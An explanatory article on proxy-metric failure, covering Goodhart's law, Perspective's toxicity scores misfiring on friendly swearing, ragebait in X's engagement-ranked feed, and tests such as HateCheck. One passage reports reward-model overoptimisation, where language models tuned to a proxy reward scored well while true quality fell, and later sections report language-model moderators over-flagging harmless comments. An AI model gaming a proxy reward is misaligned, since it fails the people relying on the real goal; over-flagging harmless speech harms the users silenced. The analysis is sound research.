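# Proxy-metric failure in deployed systems: toxicity classifiers and engagement-ranked feeds

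## Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. A company may want civil discussion under its articles, or a feed that its users are glad to have read, but its engineers can train and judge software only against quantities that a computer can calculate, so they pick one that seems to correlate with the aim. Proxy-metric failure occurs when the number looks fine, or even improves, while the aim suffers. Deployed AI models that score comments for toxicity and those that rank posts in social media feeds have both provided well-documented examples.

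Perspective, the free toxicity model that Google's Jigsaw unit has run since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026, gave high toxicity scores to friendly posts that contained swearing. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, tested it with posts by an imaginary Britney Spears fan about a new album. "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93 out of 1, a milder version also scored 0.93, and "fuck yes. the OG bad bitch is BACK" scored 0.98. With the swearing removed, "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25 and "yes. the OG britney is BACK" scored 0.08, though the last edit also replaced a slang compliment with a name, so it doesn't isolate the effect of swearing. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation, and it tells its labellers not to mark friendly profanity as toxic. The high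 scores are wrong by that standard. Three posts are only anecdotal evidence, as Surge AI admits, but its larger test pointed the same way.

The other example comes from X, formerly Twitter, where a model chooses the posts in each user's For You feed. In September 2024, NDTV reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that the algorithm "assumes that if you interact with content, you want to see more" of it, and that X cannot tell when people forward a post out of outrage. Similarly, a user who angrily argues in the replies to a politician's post makes the model more likely to show them posts like it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged the effect in August 2026, after the publication of a study of 715 American users. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier named the reply predictor as the largest contributor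 to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that attract responses by making people angry. Bier added that X had since given that predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though Bier's statement is the only evidence for the size of the drop.

A system's goal is what the people responsible for it say they want from it. The goals here are a discussion that people do not leave and a feed that its users value. A proxy is a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place. For discussions, the proxy is a score from a toxicity classifier such as Perspective, which estimates how likely readers are to see a text as toxic. A website picks a threshold, for instance 0.9, and treats everything above it as toxic. For feeds, the usual proxy is engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.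 An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by a model's predictions of how the user will engage with each one, whereas a chronological feed shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of X, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that engagement serves as a proxy because it is easy to measure. Most goals are harder to measure, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that a goal may take too long to compute, that people may be unable to write it down precisely, or that they may not know what it is.

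### An economist's footnote

Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about British banking, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make it a target. In 1970 Charles Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held and factors such as their incomes and interest rates. A stable relation would let the Bank control the money supply through interest rates alone, and the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down, and broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

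Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules itself, though critics blamed lax policy. Once free of the limits, banks competed for deposits by offering ever higher interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they had borrowed. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, held up. Goodhart saw that relations of this sort also became unreliable in most other developed countries, and that the central bank's preferred indicator nearly always broke down worst. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In its original wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

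Most people who cite Goodhart's law today have in mind a broader version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of auditing in British universities. Goodhart described a regularity that held and then failed under pressure from a regulator, while Strathern's sentence covers any measure and any target.

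### Why a noisy proxy disappoints

Goodhart's law is broad enough to cover several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper expands Scott Garrabrant's 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. Suppose a moderation team has time to read only the hundred comments with the highest toxicity scores each day. A comment can score that high because it is harmful or because it contains something the classifier happens to overrate, and most of the hundred will be there for both reasons. Selecting by score therefore also selects for overrating, so the comments turn out milder than their scores suggest.

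With a simple model one can say how much milder. Let the proxy equal the goal quantity (here, actual harm) plus noise that has nothing to do with it, and let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero. Among all comments with a proxy score of u, the expected harm is then:

expected harm = u × var(goal) / (var(goal) + var(noise))

Here var stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of harm from score, which is the covariance of harm and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is independent, that covariance is var(goal), and the variance of the score is var(goal) plus the variance of the noise.

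If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a comment that scores 4 has an expected harm of 2. This case doesn't need the formula, because harm and noise have the same distribution and add up to 4, so each contributes 2 on average. If noise has three times the variance of harm, the expected harm at a score of 4 drops to 1, and if it has a quarter of the variance, the expected harm is 3.2.

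The moderators are disappointed, but reading from the top of the list is still their best policy. With equal variances, a comment that scores 6 has an expected harm of 3, compared with 2 for a comment that scores 4. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this by far the most benign of the four variants for that reason, and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes's rule to discount the score, which means calculating the expected value of the goal given the score, as the formula does, and using that instead.

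If a proxy differed from its goal only by independent normal noise, pushing the proxy higher could never do damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but their experiment had a different result. They tuned language models to score highly on a proxy, a small model that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. The judge was a larger model, used to save the cost of human judges. As they optimised harder, the judge's score rose for a while and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce that curve, so something else must have caused the fall.

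### Where harm comes from

One candidate is the shape of the error distribution. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a high proxy score is still informative about the goal. In distributions with heavier tails, huge errors are uncommon but do occur. If the goal can only range from 0 to 1 and the errors follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, a proxy score of 20 must include a huge error and gives almost no information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this setting proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring items. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the level random selection would give.

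By their rule of thumb for such errors, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive even when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1%, as a feed does when it picks 50 posts from 5,000 candidates, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule rests on particular assumptions about the distributions, and nobody should use it to set a threshold, but it shows that a high overall correlation offers little assurance when only the top of the list is used.

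Selecting on a proxy can also push the expected value of the goal far below that of a random pick, but only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero at every level of the goal but have their heaviest tails where the goal is lowest. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens. The angry reply looks similar, because reply counts overstate a user's interest most on posts the user can't stand.

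Manheim and Garrabrant use "extremal Goodhart" for cases where an extreme proxy value occurs in a situation unlike the ordinary ones in which the proxy was checked. *Embedded Agency* likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

A toy recommender from El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows the pattern in a feed. The program shows a user 100 items, each represented by a number. An item satisfies the user more the closer it is to their current taste, which is a weighted average of a fixed preference (0.2) and everything the program has shown so far. After each item the user answers "higher" or "lower", and the program moves by some step. The designers choose the step size by running a test, but the test gives the fixed preference a weight of 50 when the true weight is 5, so it underestimates how much the items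 change the user's taste. Across 100,000 candidate step sizes, test score and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The step size that won the test, 0.19, had a true satisfaction of 986. The best one available was not far away, at 0.31, and would have reached 56,539. The example isn't compelling evidence about real platforms, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as such, but it shows that one wrong assumption about users can be enough to make a proxy fail.

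Causal Goodhart comes from intervening to change the metric, whereas extremal failures come from choosing among things that already exist. Suppose a newspaper lowers the average toxicity score of its comment section by automatically replacing every swear word with a mild one. Surge AI's edits suggest that this would lower scores sharply, since changing "Holy shit" to "Holy cow" and removing one "fucking" took a post from 0.93 to 0.25. But the conversation would be no more civil than before, because removing the swearing does not remove the hostility, even if the two often go together in comments that people write freely.

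If the commenters reworded a hostile post themselves to get it past the filter, the score would move the same way, but Manheim and Garrabrant would call that adversarial Goodhart, because people with their own aims are now manipulating the proxy. Feeds are open to the same manipulation. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about low-quality AI-generated content, includes users who suspect, though they have not measured it, that bots farm comments on such content, so that the ranking counts bot activity as human interest and spreads the content further. Garrabrant regards the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That fits the Bank of England story reasonably well, though the banks wanted market share and weren't particularly trying to deceive anyone.

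### Wrong from the start, or spoiled by use

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original Goodhart's law does not seem to be about the regressional variant, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The objection has some merit. Goodhart was describing a relation that held until someone tried to use it for control. No such pressure was involved when Perspective gave the imaginary fan's post 0.93, since the post was ordinary and the fan wasn't gaming the filter.

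Mismeasurement and over-optimisation are different failures. In mismeasurement, as with the sweary fan, the proxy was wrong on everyday cases from the start, before anyone selected hard on it or adapted to it. In over-optimisation, the proxy tracked the goal tolerably well at first, but optimising it made the match worse.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated over-optimisation in *CHASE*. One language model ranked documents, a statistical model identified the features that set the winners apart, and another language model rewrote some of the losers to have more of those features. The process ran for 20 rounds with the ranking model unchanged. At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended, weakly, to be rated better by a separate language model acting as an independent judge. By the end, this correlation was weaker in all six subject areas, and for web documents it had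 dropped from 0.20 to under 0.10. Rewriting towards randomly chosen features weakened it much less, or not at all, in the three areas where this was tested. Resembling a winner had become a poorer sign of quality, although the documents themselves did not get steadily worse and in retail even improved.

The two failures call for different checks. An operator can catch mismeasurement by comparing the proxy with careful human judgements of the goal on an ordinary sample. A proxy can pass that check and still fail through over-optimisation, as the one in the toy recommender did with its 0.8 correlation. To catch over-optimisation, the operator has to examine the items the system selects, and do so again once users and authors have had time to react. Even a well-run audit may not show which failure occurred. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*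 (2026) found more toxic content in X's For You feed than in its chronological one, which either failure could explain.

X probably has both problems. An angry reply was poor evidence of interest even before any model was trained on it, and once replies increase reach, authors have a reason to provoke them. Bier's boost for friends' posts addresses the first problem by assuming, sensibly, that a reply to a friend is better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger. It does less about authors who have already learned what makes strangers angry.

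## Turning "toxic" into a label a model can learn

Moderators at The New York Times read every reader comment before it was published. They reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day, and the paper offered comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced Perspective. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Jigsaw's own interest in a toxicity score to a meeting between its staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff came away convinced that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that idea reappears in Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

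Getting from a definition to a score takes several more steps. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes them in social science terms. Researchers start with a concept, which is broad and often contested. They narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they want to measure, and then build an instrument to measure it. For Perspective, the concept is toxicity and the construct is a one-sentence definition. The instrument consists of the comments Jigsaw collected, the form its raters filled in, the rule for combining their answers, the model, and the threshold a website applies to the model's score.

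### From "and" to "or"

According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic only if it is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This excludes teasing between friends, which may be rude but doesn't drive anyone out. It also excludes a courteous but dull comment, even if people leave because of it.

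Raters worked from a different wording. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who worked at Jigsaw, reprints the rating form. On the form, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user out of the discussion or stop them sharing their views. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this wording lets a rater apply the label for rudeness alone, or for the expected departure alone. The form has no instruction to check that anyone would leave, although "otherwise" could be read as treating rudeness as one way of driving people out. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, also uses "or" when it describes the model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave.

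The "or" widens the label, because a rater who finds all swearing rude could call the Britney Spears fan's post toxic without considering whether it would put anyone off. Jigsaw's instruction not to mark friendly profanity as toxic should prevent this, but the wording of the category encourages it. Raters also answer a question about swear words before they judge overall toxicity, which may lead them to give swearing more weight. Only an experiment with the order reversed could settle whether it does.

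Even a rater who applied the strict definition would be guessing, because the label records a stranger's prediction of whether someone would leave the discussion, not whether anyone did. Researchers also dispute whether toxic comments drive people away.

### One comment at a time

Jigsaw's training data included comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a public set of about 160,000 such comments, which 5,000 crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) rated for toxicity. Another public set has about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Rieder and Skop report that each comment for the main toxicity model had at least ten raters, all of whom Jigsaw had first tested on examples with known answers. Comments in the Civil Comments set often had fewer raters. In the threads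 that *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analysed, 66% of the comments had four.

A model learns only from the comments its makers collect, so one trained on arguments between Wikipedia editors is poorly prepared for comments by a pop star's fans. Labels can also come from work unrelated to machine learning. Jigsaw trained a separate group of models on an archive of 16 million comments from The New York Times, using the tags that moderators had attached when they rejected a comment. Many of the rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory". Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators would probably have made finer distinctions if they had known at the start how the tags would be used.

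The crowd workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, and Perspective scores text in the same way. So a slur gets the same score whether members of a group use it among themselves or a stranger directs it at them. "What an idiot" might refer to the reader or a politician. A comment that quotes an insult to object to it looks much like the insult itself. Jigsaw partly acknowledges the problem by including an "I'm not sure" option on its form for comments that could be toxic depending on the context.

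Context changes how people judge toxicity. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more comments toxic when they had contextual information. A study that Jigsaw summarises found that context can make a post seem either more or less toxic, and that leaving it out can flip a significant share of ratings. Surprisingly, the same study found that giving classifiers context did not seem to improve them. The raters clearly made use of context, but adding the previous comment to a classifier's input is evidently not enough to improve it.

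### Five raters, several answers

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all.

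All five raters chose the same answer for only 15% of the comments, though even a split between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic counts as disagreement. Agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary comment section, since half of the sample came from comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range chosen because a pilot had found low agreement there.

Some of the disagreement depends on who the raters are. With other traits held constant, the odds that a participant called a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. Men and women did not differ significantly. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios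 of probabilities. For example, if one rater has a one-in-three chance of calling a comment toxic, a rater whose odds are 1.64 times as high has a 45% chance.

Goyal and colleagues found much smaller average differences. They had three pools of raters (African American, LGBTQ, and neither) judge the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, with five raters from each pool per comment. Compared with the third pool, the LGBTQ pool had only about 4% higher odds of rating a comment toxic, and the African American pool did not differ significantly. How raters were selected may explain part of the contrast with Kumar and colleagues, who asked ordinary participants for their own opinions. The company that recruited raters for Goyal and colleagues gave candidates 50 screening questions with set answers and kept the highest scorers. Such screening makes ratings more consistent, but perhaps partly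 by excluding people who see toxicity differently.

Small average differences between rater pools can hide large differences on individual comments, because the individual differences go in both directions and cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. With five raters per pool, chance would produce some of these gaps. But 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those with no gap, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

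For profanity, the pools were that far apart on under 1% of comments. Agreement was easier here because most comments contain no swearing and the profanity scale had only three points. Still, people can usually agree on whether a comment contains a swear word even when they disagree about whether it is toxic.

Raters' beliefs matter as well as their identities. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A model trained on these raters' labels would tend to reproduce both patterns.

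### What a majority vote discards

Sap and colleagues write that most earlier research on toxic language assumed each text has one correct label and averaged a few raters' judgements to find it. Jigsaw likewise combined its raters' answers into a single label per comment. The public Civil Comments data are more informative because they give the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. Turning that fraction into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did.

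With four raters, that rule gives a comment that split them evenly the same label as one that all four found toxic. It also ignores a single vote for "toxic", which may have been a careless click that should be ignored, or may have come from the only rater who understood the comment.

Suppose one reader in ten belongs to a group that recognises a certain phrase as a slur, and everyone else thinks it harmless. With four randomly chosen raters, the chance that at least half recognise the slur is about 5%, so a comment containing it is nearly always labelled harmless in the training data. With ten raters, the chance drops to about 0.2%. Adding raters makes the label a better record of majority opinion, but in this case it also makes the label even less likely to reflect the judgment of the people the slur is aimed at.

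### How a swear word becomes a shortcut

When Rieder and Skop examined Perspective, it turned each word into a long list of numbers based on how people use that word in large collections of text, and a neural network turned those numbers into a score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its scores and the raters' labels. The network can learn to use any feature of the text that reduces this difference, whether the feature is the reason for the label or only tends to occur with it.

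Swearing does go along with toxicity. Kumar and colleagues' participants marked profanity in 59% of the comments they found slightly toxic and in 78% of those they found extremely toxic. Made-up numbers show what a model can do with such a pattern. Take 1,000 comments, of which 100 contain swearing:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No swearing | 45 | 855 | 900 |
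| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose the model learns only to flag swearing. It correctly classifies 80 toxic comments and 855 harmless ones, so it is 93.5% accurate, compared with 87.5% for a model that flags nothing. But it wrongly flags all 20 friendly comments that contain swearing and misses all 45 attacks that don't.

The rule is a shortcut, meaning it relies on a surface feature that correlated with the label in the training data. It is easy to learn because 80% of the comments with swearing are toxic, compared with only 5% of the others. To fix the remaining 65 errors, the model would have to tell affection from contempt, and it has only 20 examples of friendly swearing to learn from. Real classifiers use many features and do better than this rule, but training pushes them towards the same shortcut.

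Developers usually test a model on comments they held back from training. If they draw these at random from the same source, the test set will contain about the same mix of friendly and hostile swearing, and the rule will again be about 93.5% accurate. On a fan forum it might do far worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments there contain swearing but only 10 of these are toxic, while the other 900 include 45 attacks as before. Nine out of ten flags are then wrong, and accuracy falls to 86.5%, compared with 94.5% for flagging nothing.

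Other words can become shortcuts in the same way. Words such as "gay" appeared more often in comments that raters had marked as toxic. Jigsaw has shown that, as a result, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82.

Newer models use shortcuts too. Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the same question that Civil Comments raters had answered. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Nobody trained Haiku specifically as a toxicity classifier for this test, so it may have acquired the habit differently, but "you" is plausibly another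 word that is common in quarrels without being harmful itself. Haiku also exaggerated how much toxicity rises in deeper replies, and showing it the comment that each reply answered made the exaggeration worse.

### Why 0.9 is not 90%

Perspective's score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. A mildly rude remark that everyone recognises as rude should therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half its readers miss.

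A toxicity score also isn't the probability that a comment in real traffic is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. In Yue's news comments, only 7.6% are. When harmless comments are that much more common, they make up a larger share of the high-scoring comments.

Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate on the balanced dataset, so that 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 are toxic. For a site with a different share of toxic comments, Bayes's rule gives:

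odds that the comment is toxic = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

Here s is the score and p is the share of toxic comments on the site. For a score of 0.9 and a share of 7.6%, the odds are 9 × 0.082, or about 0.74, so the comment has a 43% chance of being toxic. If 1% of the site's comments are toxic, the same score gives an 8% chance. At a share of 7.6%, a comment would need a score of about 0.991 to have a 90% chance of being toxic. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the toxic and harmless comments on the site each resemble their counterparts in the balanced dataset.

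Kumar and colleagues' survey found a similar pattern. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher, only about half had a median rating of at least moderately toxic from five raters. For comments scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the share was 37%. The survey used different platforms and a different definition of toxic, so its closeness to the 43% is partly luck.

A website still has to choose a threshold. A higher one flags fewer harmless comments but misses more attacks, and the best compromise depends on what happens to comments that score above it. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends the comment to a moderator, but it does more if software deletes the comment unread. Conversation AI advises against automated moderation because, it says, the models make too many errors, and it suggests using scores to help human moderators choose what to review. Researchers who needed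 a yes-or-no label from Perspective often picked a threshold such as 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that they often did not report it. On a site where 7.6% of comments are toxic, the formula gives a comment with a score of 0.7 a 16% chance of being toxic.

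## Testing whether a classifier has learned swearing or harm

A classifier that has learned to spot swearing and one that has learned to spot harm will agree on most comments. To tell them apart, a tester needs friendly comments that contain swearing and hostile comments that don't, because the two classifiers would disagree on these. The friendly comments are easier to start with, since anyone can find them by searching for swear words and reading the results.

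### Friendly and hostile swearing

Surge AI ran this test on Perspective after its Britney Spears examples. Its staff, native English speakers, collected 500 real social media posts that contained swearing but weren't toxic, such as "Fuck dude, nurses are the shit", and 500 that contained swearing and were toxic. Perspective scored 87% of the toxic posts above 0.9, but also 61% of the non-toxic ones, including the post about nurses, which got 0.99.

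How often a flag is right again depends on the mix of posts. Suppose a tenth of posts with swearing are toxic. Out of 1,000 such posts, Perspective would flag 87 of the 100 toxic ones and 549 of the 900 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its flags would be right. If half the posts were toxic, about 59% would be right. Whatever the mix, a flag adds little to what the operator already knew, because it multiplies the odds that a post is toxic by only 87/61, or about 1.4. A score that responded only to the presence of swearing would multiply them by 1, so Perspective had learned something besides swearing, but not much.

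This result is out of date. Surge AI's write-up is undated but probably comes from around January 2022, when the company released another set of 1,000 posts. Jigsaw released a new version of its model that year. Surge AI blames the problem on labellers who aren't fluent in English and go by the swear words, but it sells better labelling, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. As evidence, it gives ten comments from a Google dataset that raters in India had labelled as angry, including "Hot damn" and "damn, congratulation". Ten chosen examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

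The 61% false-alarm rate also depends on what the staff considered toxic. *Surge AI's Free Toxicity Dataset* (Webb, 2022) reports that, for the other dataset, the company asked its team to pick comments they personally found toxic and gave them no strict definition. Even so, the staff would have to have mislabelled more than half of the 500 "harmless" posts for Perspective's false-alarm rate to fall to 20%.

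Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found the same weakness in the newer model. They wrote SASS, a set of 250 short texts in ten categories. Eighteen of the texts contained harmless swearing, and Perspective rated all 18 as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. Even "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 0.67, while "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off" scored 0.23. Over the whole set, Perspective flagged only 5% of the texts they considered toxic.

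That 5% means little because SASS was designed to make Perspective fail. For most of the toxic texts, the researchers tested candidates on Perspective and kept those that scored below 0.5. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model given a few examples, caught 52%. The researchers then compared the two on 1,000 tweets that had not been chosen with Perspective in mind. The scores were close, at 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3, on a combined measure of misses and false alarms that runs from 0 to 1. A set like SASS can show what kinds of mistake a classifier makes, but not how often it makes them.

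### Changing one thing at a time

Changing only the swearing in a sentence shows what a classifier reacts to more cleanly than comparing friendly posts with hostile ones, which differ in many ways besides their tone. Piedras and colleagues cite an early example from a 2018 paper by Gröndahl and others, in which adding the F-word to "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of sentences for such tests. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful cases, and the other eleven contain harmless cases that look similar, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The groups draw on earlier research and interviews with staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers dropped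 any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

HateCheck tests for hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at people because they belong to a protected group. That is a narrower construct than toxicity. Röttger and colleagues therefore tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which Jigsaw offers alongside the toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5. These are some of the results from December 2020:

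| Kind of test case | Correct label | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with swearing | Hateful | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | Not hateful | 28% |
| Hateful statements quoted to condemn them | Not hateful | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 4% |

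The identity-attack score handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, even though it comes from the same product that gave most of Surge AI's friendly posts scores above 0.9. An operator therefore has to test the particular score it uses, because a good result for one score is little evidence about another. The identity-attack score also relied on shortcuts, in its case slurs and hateful phrases. Its success with harmless swearing may be partly due to easy test cases such as "Shit, I forgot my keys", which mentions no group that could be attacked.

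In *Profanity as a cue* (2026), Ye, Song and colleagues used HateCheck to isolate the effect of swearing. They sorted its sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then edited them in three ways. They blanked out the swear word ("The ___ train is late again"), replaced it with a tag marking only that a profanity had been there, or added profanity to the end of sentences that had none. They gave the edited sentences to Perspective, to four small open language models (8 to 14 billion parameters), and to Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation.

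Blanking out the swear word in harmless sentences sharply raised the models' accuracy, often to nearly 100%, so the word alone had been causing false alarms. Blanking out words in hateful sentences made every model worse, Perspective most of all, but this is weaker evidence because the edit can remove the hate along with the word. For example, the HateCheck template "You are just a [slur] to me" is no longer clearly hateful with the slur blanked out. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Replacing the word with a tag reduced performance much less than blanking it out, which suggests that the models rely more on the presence of profanity than on particular words.

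Adding swearing barely changed the language models' answers on hateful sentences, but it greatly reduced their accuracy on harmless ones. Part of that drop may be reasonable. HateCheck's harmless sentences include "I live with two [group]", which can sound like a complaint when followed by "Fuck." Ye and colleagues used only swear words that target nobody, but the reader still has to guess why the writer is swearing.

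Perhaps surprisingly, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones when swearing was added. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss in larger models and often increased it in smaller ones. Neither finding is strong evidence, because the larger models had only 12 or 14 billion parameters against 8 billion, and the reasoning prompt told the models to look for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful, which may have focused them on the swearing.

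Llama Guard 3 held up best. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its training for moderation, which is plausible, but they didn't test the explanation. The model's advantage also disappeared on their second dataset, REACT, which has sentences in several languages about groups such as war victims and LGBTQ people. With no examples in the prompt, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 77% of REACT's harmless sentences with profanity, tied for the lowest of any model. The plain Llama 3.1 model of the same size got 92%.

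Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave eleven language models comments from Civil Comments that human raters had found harmless. Larger models tended to wrongly flag fewer of these comments than smaller models in the same family, although every model flagged comments more often when they contained an offensive term. This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues outright, since a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still be strongly influenced by an added swear word.

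The most direct evidence on stronger models comes from *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are far more capable than anything Ye and colleagues used, though newer models have since overtaken them. In one test, the models had to judge only the wording of a comment and were told to excuse toxic words that were mild, joking, quoted or meant positively, unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. On 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those it should have flagged and Gemini caught 91%, but their overall accuracy was only 63% and 57%, mostly because of false alarms.

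The researchers created the test's correct labels by applying fixed rules to ratings from another language model, GPT-4.1. When five people checked a sample of 200 comments, their majority agreed with the labels on wording 82% of the time. Label errors therefore explain some of the apparent mistakes but probably not most, so even a strong model evidently doesn't always excuse friendly swearing when told to.

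### Names, dialects and reclaimed slurs

Swearing is the most obvious shortcut, but not the only one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments with no offensive term, and these would remain if an operator fixed only the swearing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, even labeled "Yes you are." toxic. Comments without offensive terms were more than five times as common in the data, however, so an offensive term still made a false alarm roughly five times as likely.

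Finding the other words takes a more systematic version of the one-change test. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, started from the early models' trouble with sentences such as "I am a gay man". They made a list of 51 words for groups of people and put them into sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Since every group's word appears in the same sentences, a difference in error rates between groups must come from the word. They add up the differences like this:

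false positive equality difference = sum over all words t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all harmless examples that the model flags at the chosen threshold, and FPRₜ is the same share among examples containing the word t. The sum of the absolute differences between FPR and FPRₜ across the words is zero if every word's rate equals the overall rate. A matching sum uses the share of toxic examples that the model misses.

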